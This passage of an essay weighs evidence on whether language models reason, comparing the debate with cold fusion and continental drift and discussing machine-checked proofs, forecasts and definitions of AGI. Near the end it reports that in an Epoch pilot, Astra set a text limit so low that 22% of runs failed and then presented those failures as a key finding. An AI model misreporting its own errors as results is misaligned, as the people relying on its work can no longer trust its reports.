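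Mossel revised the paper in June as *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), which presents the alternatives more starkly: a model either reasons its way to something new or reproduces somebody's work without credit. He describes how such plagiarism can happen without anyone lying. A user asks a model where a proof came from, gets the reply that it searched and found nothing, and then announces the proof as new. Mossel wants public access to the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself and the full transcript before a discovery by an AI system is accepted. The transcript is the easiest of these to supply. The training data matter most, and no major commercial model comes with them, although IBM has released the data, training procedure and model for its Granite family.

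These are reasonable requests, but "not refutable" is too strong. Mossel's own examples include claims that outsiders weakened without any of this access. After Google DeepMind announced new matrix multiplication algorithms in 2022, Kauers and Moosbauer showed that standard search methods could find some of them. When the company reported that another of its systems had found 2.2 million new crystals, Cheetham and Seshadri argued that many were unstable or trivial variations on known ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't need the training data either. They changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that language models did worse, which counts against a claim of robust reasoning.

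Researchers can also set tasks that are hard to solve by recall. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes one where models fill gaps in formal proofs. In one problem with 46 equations to choose from, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview filled a gap with 35 steps, each citing a single equation, so a reader can check every step. Accuracy fell sharply as the gaps grew, and models broke down almost completely when the gap and the list of equations were both large. These results would refute a claim that the models can reason reliably at any length.

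Mossel has shown that one old paper containing the same proof would refute a claim of novelty, but that no search can fully confirm the claim without the training data. A company could fix this at any time by releasing the data. The problem is also more serious in some cases than in others. A model is much more likely to have found a forgotten lemma in a Russian journal than a complete proof of a famous conjecture that every specialist had overlooked. Even full disclosure wouldn't end the argument, because people disagree about how much a proof must differ from earlier ones to count as reasoning. Mathematicians also combine known results, and journals don't require them to disclose everything they have read.

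### "You prompted it wrongly"

When a language model fails a test, its defenders often blame the test, much as believers in cold fusion blamed the palladium for failed experiments. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used puzzles of increasing difficulty to test models trained to reason at length. Past a certain level of difficulty, the models' accuracy collapsed. The researchers concluded that such models match patterns and do not reason from general principles. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* describes the dispute that followed.

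Alex Lawsen replied to Apple within days, listing Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author. RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* quotes the reply's main objections. Some of the puzzles had no solution, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. Others required longer answers than the models could produce. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen discs take at least 32,767, and Apple had asked the models to list every one. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, the models could write it.

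Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) introduces a further reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. This third paper accepted that the flaws undermined Apple's strongest claims, but objected that writing a program is a different ability from carrying out thousands of steps without losing track. The objection seems fair because, although the unsolvable puzzles were a mistake, asking for a program replaced one test with another.

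The objection that a model was prompted wrongly can sometimes be shown to be right, because anyone can hold the model fixed, change one thing and see whether the result changes. OpenAI and then the ARC Prize Foundation did this with the harness for ARC-AGI-3. Nobody has done the same with loading in cold fusion. Believers named a threshold, but they never gave other laboratories a recipe that reliably produced heat.

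Successes can also be easier to verify in AI than in cold fusion. A few per cent of excess heat might be a real effect or the result of a badly calibrated thermometer. If a model solves a puzzle that takes thousands of moves, anybody can check the moves, and luck is not a serious explanation. So one clean success can show that an ability exists, while a failure may reflect only the test conditions. Defenders of AI may therefore be tempted to excuse any failure by imagining a better prompt. A good enough prompt may contain half the answer, so Mossel is right to want the transcript. The excuse is credible once somebody publishes the better prompt and gets the result with it on new problems.

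### Proofs that a computer can check

The strongest evidence against Mossel's charge came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

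Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Users write out a theorem and every step of its proof, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a professor, a company or a machine wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, but that is far less work than refereeing hundreds of pages. A Lean proof is more like Collins's laser than Weber's bars, because everyone can recognise success.

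The results include proofs of some of the best-known conjectures in the theory of computation. One of OpenAI's October proofs was of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximate methods for many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, which Aaronson covers in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). All three proofs have versions in Lean.

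They answer much of Mossel's list. A model could have copied a proof of VP ≠ VNP only if someone had already written one and the specialists who had been looking for it for more than forty years had missed it. Updates to the model don't matter, because the proof stays the same. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. The single prompts leave little room for a human to have supplied the ideas, and the total shows how often the model failed. We know from the record what mathematicians could do on the famous problems without AI. Mossel's worry remains serious for the obscure ones, where an old solution could easily have escaped notice.

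Outsiders can check the October proofs on their own computers, but they still cannot repeat the discovery, because the model is unreleased and they cannot give it a new problem. By contrast, anyone could build Fleischmann and Pons's cell, but nobody could confirm their result. OpenAI's position is much better for a claim about mathematics but weaker for one about a machine's general ability, because the successes are a sample the company chose to produce, in the subject where computers can most easily check the answers.

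A developer can let a model attempt a problem millions of times, have Lean grade every attempt and train on the ones that pass. Most human work has no such grader, so these models may be extraordinary at mathematics for a reason that won't help them run a school or calm a frightened patient. But the ability to find a new construction may also carry over to other subjects, and Chen and colleagues, who placed revolutionary breakthroughs in a tier above anything they required, could reasonably say that the models have now exceeded their standard. Checking the proofs in Lean can't settle what they imply about general intelligence.

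Mathematicians disagree about what a solved problem is worth. In September, before most of these results, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that solutions had only ever been a proxy for understanding, the real aim of mathematics.

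## Why did continental drift win in the end, and do rival views of language models predict different things?

Scientists rejected cold fusion within months and have had little reason to change their minds. Most geologists, especially in the United States, also rejected continental drift in the 1920s, but by about 1970 nearly all geologists accepted it. The main reason was a few measurements that were easy to explain if continents moved and almost impossible to explain otherwise.

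### Wegener's case and its rejection

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in January 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. He expanded the argument into a book in 1915. The coastlines of South America and Africa fit together, but he relied more on fossils and rocks. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small freshwater reptile, are found only in South America and southern Africa. Mountain belts stop at one shore of the Atlantic and resume at the other. About 300 million years ago, glaciers scraped the rocks of India, Australia, southern Africa and South America, which is hard to explain if India was then in the tropics. Wegener compared this evidence to fitting together the pieces of a torn newspaper and finding that the lines of print run straight across.

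Other geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. Wegener replied that continents are made of light rock floating on denser rock, so a bridge of the same material could not sink. But his own theory had a physical problem too, since no known force could push a continent through the ocean floor. He suggested the tides and an effect of the Earth's rotation, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both were far too weak. Wegener also relied on inaccurate longitude readings, which seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by several metres a year or more. The real figure is about two centimetres.

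The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), thinks the lack of a known force does not adequately explain why geologists rejected the theory, though many accounts give that as the reason. Geologists had accepted ice ages without knowing what caused them. They also had a possible force for drift by about 1930. The British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust and that these currents carry the continents along, but few Americans were persuaded.

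Oreskes traces much of the American resistance to beliefs about how to do geology. American geologists learned to gather observations first and consider several hypotheses, while Wegener had argued for one. At a symposium in New York in 1926, the palaeontologist Edward Berry accused him of searching selectively for support until he reached a state of "auto-intoxication". Drift also conflicted with the model of the crust that American surveyors had used successfully to interpret gravity measurements. Maudlin's objection to Chen and colleagues is similar, because higher scores would not remove it.

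### Stripes on the sea floor

New evidence came from magnetism. When lava cools, its iron minerals record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles. If *I* is the angle between the recorded field and the horizontal, the latitude λ at which the rock formed is given by

tan *I* = 2 tan λ.

A rock with an angle of 49° therefore formed at a latitude of about 30°. In the 1950s Keith Runcorn, Edward Irving and others used such readings to trace the magnetic pole's apparent position over time. Rocks from Europe and North America gave two separate paths of similar shape, which coincided if one closed the Atlantic. This persuaded Runcorn, who had opposed drift. Most geologists remained unconvinced, and as with Weber's bars, they had respectable reasons to doubt the measurements. The rocks might have lost their original magnetism, or the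 ancient field might have had a more complicated shape.

In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess suggested that molten rock rises at the ridges in the middle of the oceans, hardens into new sea floor and moves outward on both sides. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge published a way to test this in *Nature* in September 1963. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times. If new sea floor keeps the direction of the field in which it hardened, the floor should carry parallel stripes of alternating magnetism, and the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea that year, but two journals rejected his paper.

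The idea soon became precise enough to fail. Other researchers were dating the reversals from lava flows on land. If the floor moves away from the ridge at a steady speed *v*, a reversal that happened *t* years ago should appear at a distance

*x* = *v* × *t*

on each side. One value of *v* has to place every stripe correctly. At 4.5 centimetres a year, for example, a reversal 700,000 years ago should lie 31.5 kilometres from the ridge.

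The research ship *Eltanin* crossed the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge in 1965, and Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published the results the following year. They worked at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, where opposition to drift was strong. The magnetic profile called *Eltanin-19* was almost perfectly symmetrical about the ridge, and a spreading rate of 4.5 centimetres a year fitted the known magnetic reversals of the past 3.4 million years. The profile also included a brief reversal, about 900,000 years old, that other researchers had only just identified in lava from New Mexico.

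Earthquakes provided a separate test. Faults break the mid-ocean ridges into segments, each offset from the next. If a fault had torn apart a ridge that was once continuous, its two sides should still slip in the direction that made the offset. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson pointed out that if the sea floor was spreading, the two sides should slip the opposite way between the segments, because new rock moves outward from each segment. He called faults of this kind *transform faults*. Lynn Sykes, also at Lamont, checked his prediction in 1967 with a worldwide network of seismographs that the United States had set up partly to detect nuclear tests. In all ten earthquakes he studied on such faults, the rock had slipped in the direction Wilson predicted.

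Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why such results can move even an opponent:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the theory is true ÷ its probability if the theory is false).

Suppose a doubter gave drift a 1% chance and thought that, if drift were wrong, each fault was equally likely to slip in either direction. Without drift, the chance of all ten slipping the way it predicted would be 1 in 1,024, so this result would move the doubter's odds from 99 to 1 against drift to about 10 to 1 in favour. The old view of these faults did even worse, because it implied the opposite direction all ten times. The stripes were new evidence of a different type, collected partly by people who expected drift to be wrong, and one simple process explained both results.

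Geologists still didn't agree on what force moved the continents, which supports Oreskes's view that the lack of a mechanism was never the only objection. Jeffreys rejected drift until his death in 1989, long after the dispute had closed.

### How have forecasts about language models turned out?

The two camps on language models have made plenty of forecasts, and both have mixed records. These are some of the ones specific enough to check:

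| Date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | LeCun: no model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong. Chatbots could explain this by 2023 |
| April 2024 | Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models: AI will probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025 | Wrong. OpenAI itself began to speak of an "AGI era" only in September 2026 |
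| June 2024 | Marcus: GPT-5 will not appear in 2024 and will still make things up | Right on both counts. It appeared in August 2025 |
| June 2024 | Chollet: language models will probably not solve ARC-AGI-1 just by getting bigger | Disputed. OpenAI's o3 did very well six months later, but greater size was not the only change |
| January 2025 | LeCun: within five years nobody sensible will use language models as the central part of an AI system | Open until 2030. They are still the central part of the leading systems |
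| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for the software industry as a whole |
| March 2026 | Chollet: AI will saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | Too slow by half with a developer's own memory features. Not yet true on the standard harness |

Outsiders have predicted progress no better. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score a language model would get by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected about 13%, and the best score was 50%.

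Missing a date does limited damage to a general view. If Amodei was a year or two early about code, language models could still lead to AGI, and Marcus could be right about GPT-5 without showing that they won't. LeCun's claim about the table was closer to a proper test because he said that text could never teach this, whatever the size of the model. He had an argument about longer answers, too. If a model has a probability *e* of making a fatal error with each word, and the errors are independent, then the probability that an answer of *n* words is correct is

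P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If a model makes an average of one error per thousand words, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-word answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded in 2023 that models which write one word at a time could not be fixed without a major redesign. Models still write that way, but they have since produced long proofs that a computer has checked. The formula is correct, but its assumptions are wrong, because a model can notice a mistake and go back, and further training can reduce *e*. Accuracy does still fall on longer tasks, as the tests with gaps in formal proofs showed.

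Proponents have one forecast as precise as anything in the drift case. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. With enough data and computing power, each doubling in size cuts the loss by about 5%. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used such curves to forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The forecast succeeded, but it doesn't show which side is right, because LeCun has never denied that bigger models predict words better. He disputes whether predicting words well leads to human-level intelligence, which the curve doesn't test.

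Some well-known claims are impossible to check. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". He gave no date, so no failure could refute him. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". We can't test that because we can't observe how the field would have developed if OpenAI had acted differently.

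Sceptics have also been too quick to announce a plateau. An essay in Fortune (2025) pointed out that Grok 3, with 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, still got basic questions wrong. When GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, an article in Futurism said this partly confirmed critics' suspicions that progress was running out. In spring 2026 the blogger ddxgz expressed surprise in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% on the new test. Astra scored 62.7% on it in September, using the same harness.

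### A fair revision or a rescue?

After a failed forecast, people usually adjust their view and keep most of it. Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of doing this repeatedly, but it is not wrong in itself. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one bad result. They protect a *hard core* of central claims by changing the assumptions around it. Lakatos called a series of such changes *progressive* if each new version predicts something that nobody would otherwise have expected, and at least some of those predictions come true. He called it *degenerating* if the changes only accommodate results that are already known.

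Uranus and Mercury illustrate the difference. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated its position, and in 1846 found Neptune nearby. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both proposals began as attempts to save Newton's theory, and both were reasonable because astronomers knew where to look for the planets. Continuing to believe in Vulcan by supposing it was invisible would have been rescuing the theory, because no search could have tested that claim.

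Chollet's record looks better by this standard than his row in the table suggests. In mid-2024 he thought progress from scaling alone had plateaued. In December o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet responded that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison 2024), and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier model in the GPT family could. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he now argues that the era of simply enlarging models is over and that systems which adapt to new problems will take over.

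Chollet's doubts were about scaling alone, and OpenAI had also trained o3 to reason at length before answering. A critic could still say that he reclassified o3 to rescue his theory, since it remains a language model. But Chollet then made new forecasts that could fail, and a reader on Hacker News quotes him as admitting that Astra's progress came about twice as fast as he had anticipated. ARC Prize was just as open about its own failed forecast on the number of moves, and found that the leading models play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. The foundation's revisions are fair, though they have moved it closer to its opponents.

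Proponents have revised their view as well. "Scaling" once meant larger networks and more text. After the disappointments of early 2025, it increasingly included giving a model more time to reason and rewarding it for correct answers. With this change, proponents conceded something to Marcus and Chollet, who had said that size and text would not be enough. The change was still progressive in Lakatos's sense, because it led people to expect, correctly, that scores on difficult problems would rise with the amount of reasoning.

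Lakatos did not think anyone could use his distinction to decide when to give up on a programme. A degenerating programme can recover, as drift did when magnetism revived it after two decades of little headway. LeCun could point to this. He left Meta to co-found a company that builds the alternative he favours, and in July 2026 he was still calling the era of language models a detour, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He said the models are "completely useless, essentially" for signals from industrial sensors or video. A language model that reliably ran a household robot from its cameras would be strong evidence against his view.

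### Did Astra vindicate its critics?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs *neurosymbolic* methods, which combine neural networks with older techniques that manipulate explicit symbols by rules. In a September 2025 essay quoted by Simanaitis (2025), he made this case and suggested building in basic concepts such as time, space and causality. On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus welcomed part of the news. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product now creates and manipulates symbolic models of the world.

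In examples ARC Prize had published, Astra wrote notes in a compressed algebra of its own while playing. The line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for moving coloured mechanisms in a set order, and "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gives a player's position, load and direction. In a different set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote a small library of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a navigation program, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

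A proponent of scaling can claim the same notes as a success. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody built an algebra into Astra, so the notes suggest that a neural network can learn to invent symbols when they help. Both sides can claim the notes because Marcus's programme contains at least two claims. The first is that a system needs explicit symbols to reason reliably, and Astra supports this. The second is that engineers have to supply some of the symbolic machinery, and the notes are evidence against this if Astra developed its notation through ordinary training. Marcus can't tell whether it did because, as he complains, OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works.

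Marcus had claimed vindication before, including in the title of his 2025 post about o3 and Grok 4. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* also claimed vindication for Apple's paper on reasoning. Lakatos would ask what result could have counted against Marcus's view. Marcus can cite both a model's failure without symbols and its success with them as support, but a model that succeeded without any would be a real problem for him. One could test for this by preventing Astra from writing notes or code and measuring how far its score fell. Comparing two similarly trained systems, only one of which had symbolic parts designed by engineers, would test the more ambitious claim.

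Marcus labelled his response "VERY tentative" and made some forecasts in it. He expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify, to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and to look less impressive after the initial excitement. He thinks the key question is how robust its world models are. He has also bet money on harder tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

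The notes are more awkward for LeCun. Brown University (2026) quotes him defining a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. He adds that such a system can be used for planning. Astra seems to meet this definition inside its games, although the games are small, fully predictable and presented as text. LeCun would presumably reply that data from real sensors are noisy and high-dimensional. He was making that argument long before Astra, so he didn't invent it to explain away the result, but it leaves him defending a narrower claim than the one about the table.

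Earlier evidence for world models was much weaker. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that they could read the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of the language model Llama-2. In response, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, fed data about places, including coordinates blurred with noise, into a small network with random settings and recovered a rough map of the world from its activity. If an untrained network can yield a map, finding one is poor evidence of understanding. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their network received the coordinates as input whereas Llama-2 received only names, but it shows why a test needs a control. Astra's notes are better evidence because it used them to choose moves that worked.

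The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that having a world model is a matter of degree, and that a single mistake cannot show that it is absent. He was replying on Astral Codex Ten to Marcus, who had argued from the silly mistakes of earlier GPT models that they had no world model. Alexander suggested that people don't have one in the strict sense either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who did a little better than the language model.

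### Goats after the apocalypse

The sociologist Harry Collins, who described the experimenters' regress, and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue that language models seem to be getting cleverer because people keep writing down more of what they know (*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, 2026). They say new scientific ideas circulate first in conversation among small groups of experts, and only those that survive reach print. Language models learn mostly from print, so on this account they should fail at whatever people have not yet discussed in writing, and succeed once the discussion has appeared.

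Collins and Thorne's main example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing one holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. The contestant should accept, because the first box has a 1/3 chance of holding the car and the remaining box has a 2/3 chance. In 2023 the data scientist Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version with glass doors, so the contestant could see the car. It still recommended switching. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly, and Collins and Thorne think either the models had learned from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or their developers had corrected them.

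In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne then gave 20 models a new version in which the few survivors of an apocalypse were playing the same game, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 recommended switching. Seven answers mentioned the apocalypse, but none included the possibility that the survivors might prefer a goat. Collins and Thorne also put the question to people, after explaining the original problem and its solution. They received 14 replies and discarded four, two that gave no reasons and two that disputed the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a goat might now be worth more than a car. Six people would have stayed with the first box, one wanted the opened box, and three thought it depended on which prize the contestant wanted.

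For someone who wants a goat, the first box has a 2/3 chance of holding one, the other closed box has a 1/3 chance, and the opened box certainly holds one. So the respondent who chose the opened box had the best answer, if the rules allowed it. Two of the people who would have stayed wrongly thought the odds were even.

The contrast is striking, but the experiment was small and the comparison unequal. The people had just heard the standard solution when they got the same puzzle with an apocalypse added, so they would naturally look for a catch. The models received only the altered puzzle. One of the discarded replies was also a bare "yes", the same answer the models gave. And the puzzle doesn't specify what the contestant wants, so the usual answer isn't exactly a mistake. Still, the experiment does show that the models followed a familiar pattern and missed a hint that people noticed.

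Collins and Thorne expect models to handle the new puzzle differently within a year or two, once people have discussed their paper. That result would fit both their account and the view that models are getting better at reasoning. By Bayes' rule, it should hardly change anyone's mind, because both sides give it a similar probability. If models continue to fail, Collins and Thorne can say that the discussion hasn't spread far enough. Their account can also attribute a failure to too much text rather than too little. They describe *overshadowing*, in which a model ignores a change to a standard puzzle because so much has been written about the standard version. GPT-4o, told that a dead cat had gone into Schrödinger's box, put the cat's chance of being alive a day later at 50%.

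Collins and Thorne's account does rule out success on a new kind of question that nobody has discussed. They say that in such cases "LLMs fail", which makes the account testable. Their own paper contains some evidence against it. After ChatGPT had learned to handle the glass doors, Collins tried a version with opaque doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT answered perfectly. Not many people had probably written about that. Collins and Thorne admit that how the model did it "remains a puzzle".

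A better test would give the models of April 2025 and current ones the published apocalypse puzzle, along with several dozen new variants that are just as strange and have been kept off the internet. If the newer models improved only on the published puzzle, that would strongly support Collins and Thorne. If they improved just as much on the secret ones, the written record of the published puzzle could not explain the gain. People should also attempt the secret puzzles, with no more instruction than the models get.

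Solutions to problems that no human had solved are even stronger evidence. If models get cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer", as Collins and Thorne put it, they should not produce a proof that nobody had found. The machine-checked proofs of October and November 2026 seem to contradict the general claim. The models probably did not copy their solutions to the most famous of these problems, and mathematicians' conversations cannot have contained the answers either.

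Collins and Thorne had left room for some such results by allowing that machines may contribute to *hypernormal* science, such as molecular biology, in which everyone agrees so completely on assumptions and procedures that research consists of solving set puzzles. They published this exception before the proofs appeared, so they didn't invent it to explain them away, and mathematicians do agree unusually well on what counts as a proof. But they also say that hypernormal work needs only time and resources, not creativity, which poorly describes the Unique Games proof, with its completely new construction. To keep mathematics inside the exception, they would have to drop the condition that the work needs no creativity, and the exception would then cover any field where people agree on how to check an answer. The revision would be fair if they listed in advance the fields they consider hypernormal,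 so that a discovery by a language model in any other field would count against their view.

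## Is this only a dispute about the word "intelligence"?

People can accept that Astra won its games and that OpenAI's models proved new theorems, and still disagree about whether such models are intelligent. They may mean different things by the word. Philosophers call a disagreement *verbal* if it exists only for that reason, as when a cook and a botanist argue about whether a tomato is a vegetable. If the dispute over language models were entirely verbal, no test result could end it.

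### What each definition would measure

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so anyone applying that definition would have to compare machines with people across the whole economy. The closest comparison is GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations. The charter doesn't specify whether "work" includes nursing, cooking and building. If it does, an AI system that did office work perfectly might still not qualify as AGI.

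François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. Suppose two pupils start with the same knowledge and reach the same grade, one after ten lessons and the other after a hundred. They are equally skilled, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent. A full measurement would therefore need a record of everything a system knew and practised beforehand. ARC-AGI-3 supplies part of this by counting moves within a game, but it doesn't count the experience a model gained in training.

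Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had collected about seventy definitions of intelligence when they proposed a formula in 2007. They wanted to capture an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An environment μ is any situation that gives the agent observations and rewards, and E is the set of all environments a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Simpler environments count for more. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, compared with about one in a million for a twenty-bit program.

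Nobody can calculate Υ for a person or a machine, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Even this definition, the most abstract of these, also requires someone to choose the programming language used to measure the programs. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the result depends on this choice, and that a perverse enough one can give a good agent a low score.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. The next two levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the highest requires outperforming everyone. Morris and colleagues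 rated the ChatGPT of 2023 "Emerging" and thought "Competent" was closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed scoring AI systems on ten abilities. They took these from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Fortune (2026) describes as the best-tested model of human cognition. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth ten points, and a well-educated adult would get 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

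Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores, so a strength can make up for a weakness. If they had multiplied the scores, GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage would have made its total zero. Someone who thinks a mind must be able to form lasting memories to be general would prefer multiplication, and no measurement of GPT-5 could prove them wrong.

### Judging Astra

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, a research society that runs an annual conference on AGI, compared the model with proposed tests of general intelligence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Jensen Huang nor Greg Brockman had specified a definition, test or threshold. The tests range from Alan Turing's imitation game to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For the imitation game, the society could cite only results from earlier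 GPT models. Astra had not been directly tested on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. So "OpenAI has built AGI" and "Astra is AGI" are different claims, though people often treat them as one.

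OpenAI's economic definition is the hardest to apply fairly. The news site EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement of Astra gave no GDPval score. A high score might not have settled much, because the research group Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted.

Models do far worse on another test of paid work, the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 16.1% of the projects, the highest score so far, and that GPT-5.5 did so on 6.3%. So an OpenAI model failed on more than nine in ten of these projects, even though an earlier one had equalled experts on a different test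 of valuable work. There seems to be no figure for Astra.

Epoch AI did test Astra on real work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this "still a failed task" because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

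Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt and staff now partly automate it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

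These results count against the claim that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, but they come from one small organisation with skilled staff. Most people would fail Epoch's tasks too. Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves unstated which humans, tasks and conditions have been chosen. Epoch compares models with its employees, ARC Prize with ordinary people, Morris and colleagues with skilled adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult.

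| Definition | What is known about Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: outperforms people at most valuable work | No GDPval score. Meets 65% of Epoch's requirements | Not shown. Epoch's results suggest it isn't |
| Chollet: learns new skills as efficiently as people | Needs fewer moves than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. Efficiency in most other settings is unmeasured | Only within the games. ARC Prize declines to call it AGI |
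| Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments | Nobody can calculate it | No answer possible |
| Morris and colleagues: rank among skilled adults | No comparison across a wide enough range of tasks | At least "Emerging". "Competent" is undecided |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities | No published profile. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 | Unmeasured |
| Chen and colleagues: almost all cognitive tasks a person can do | Stronger than models they had already accepted | Yes |

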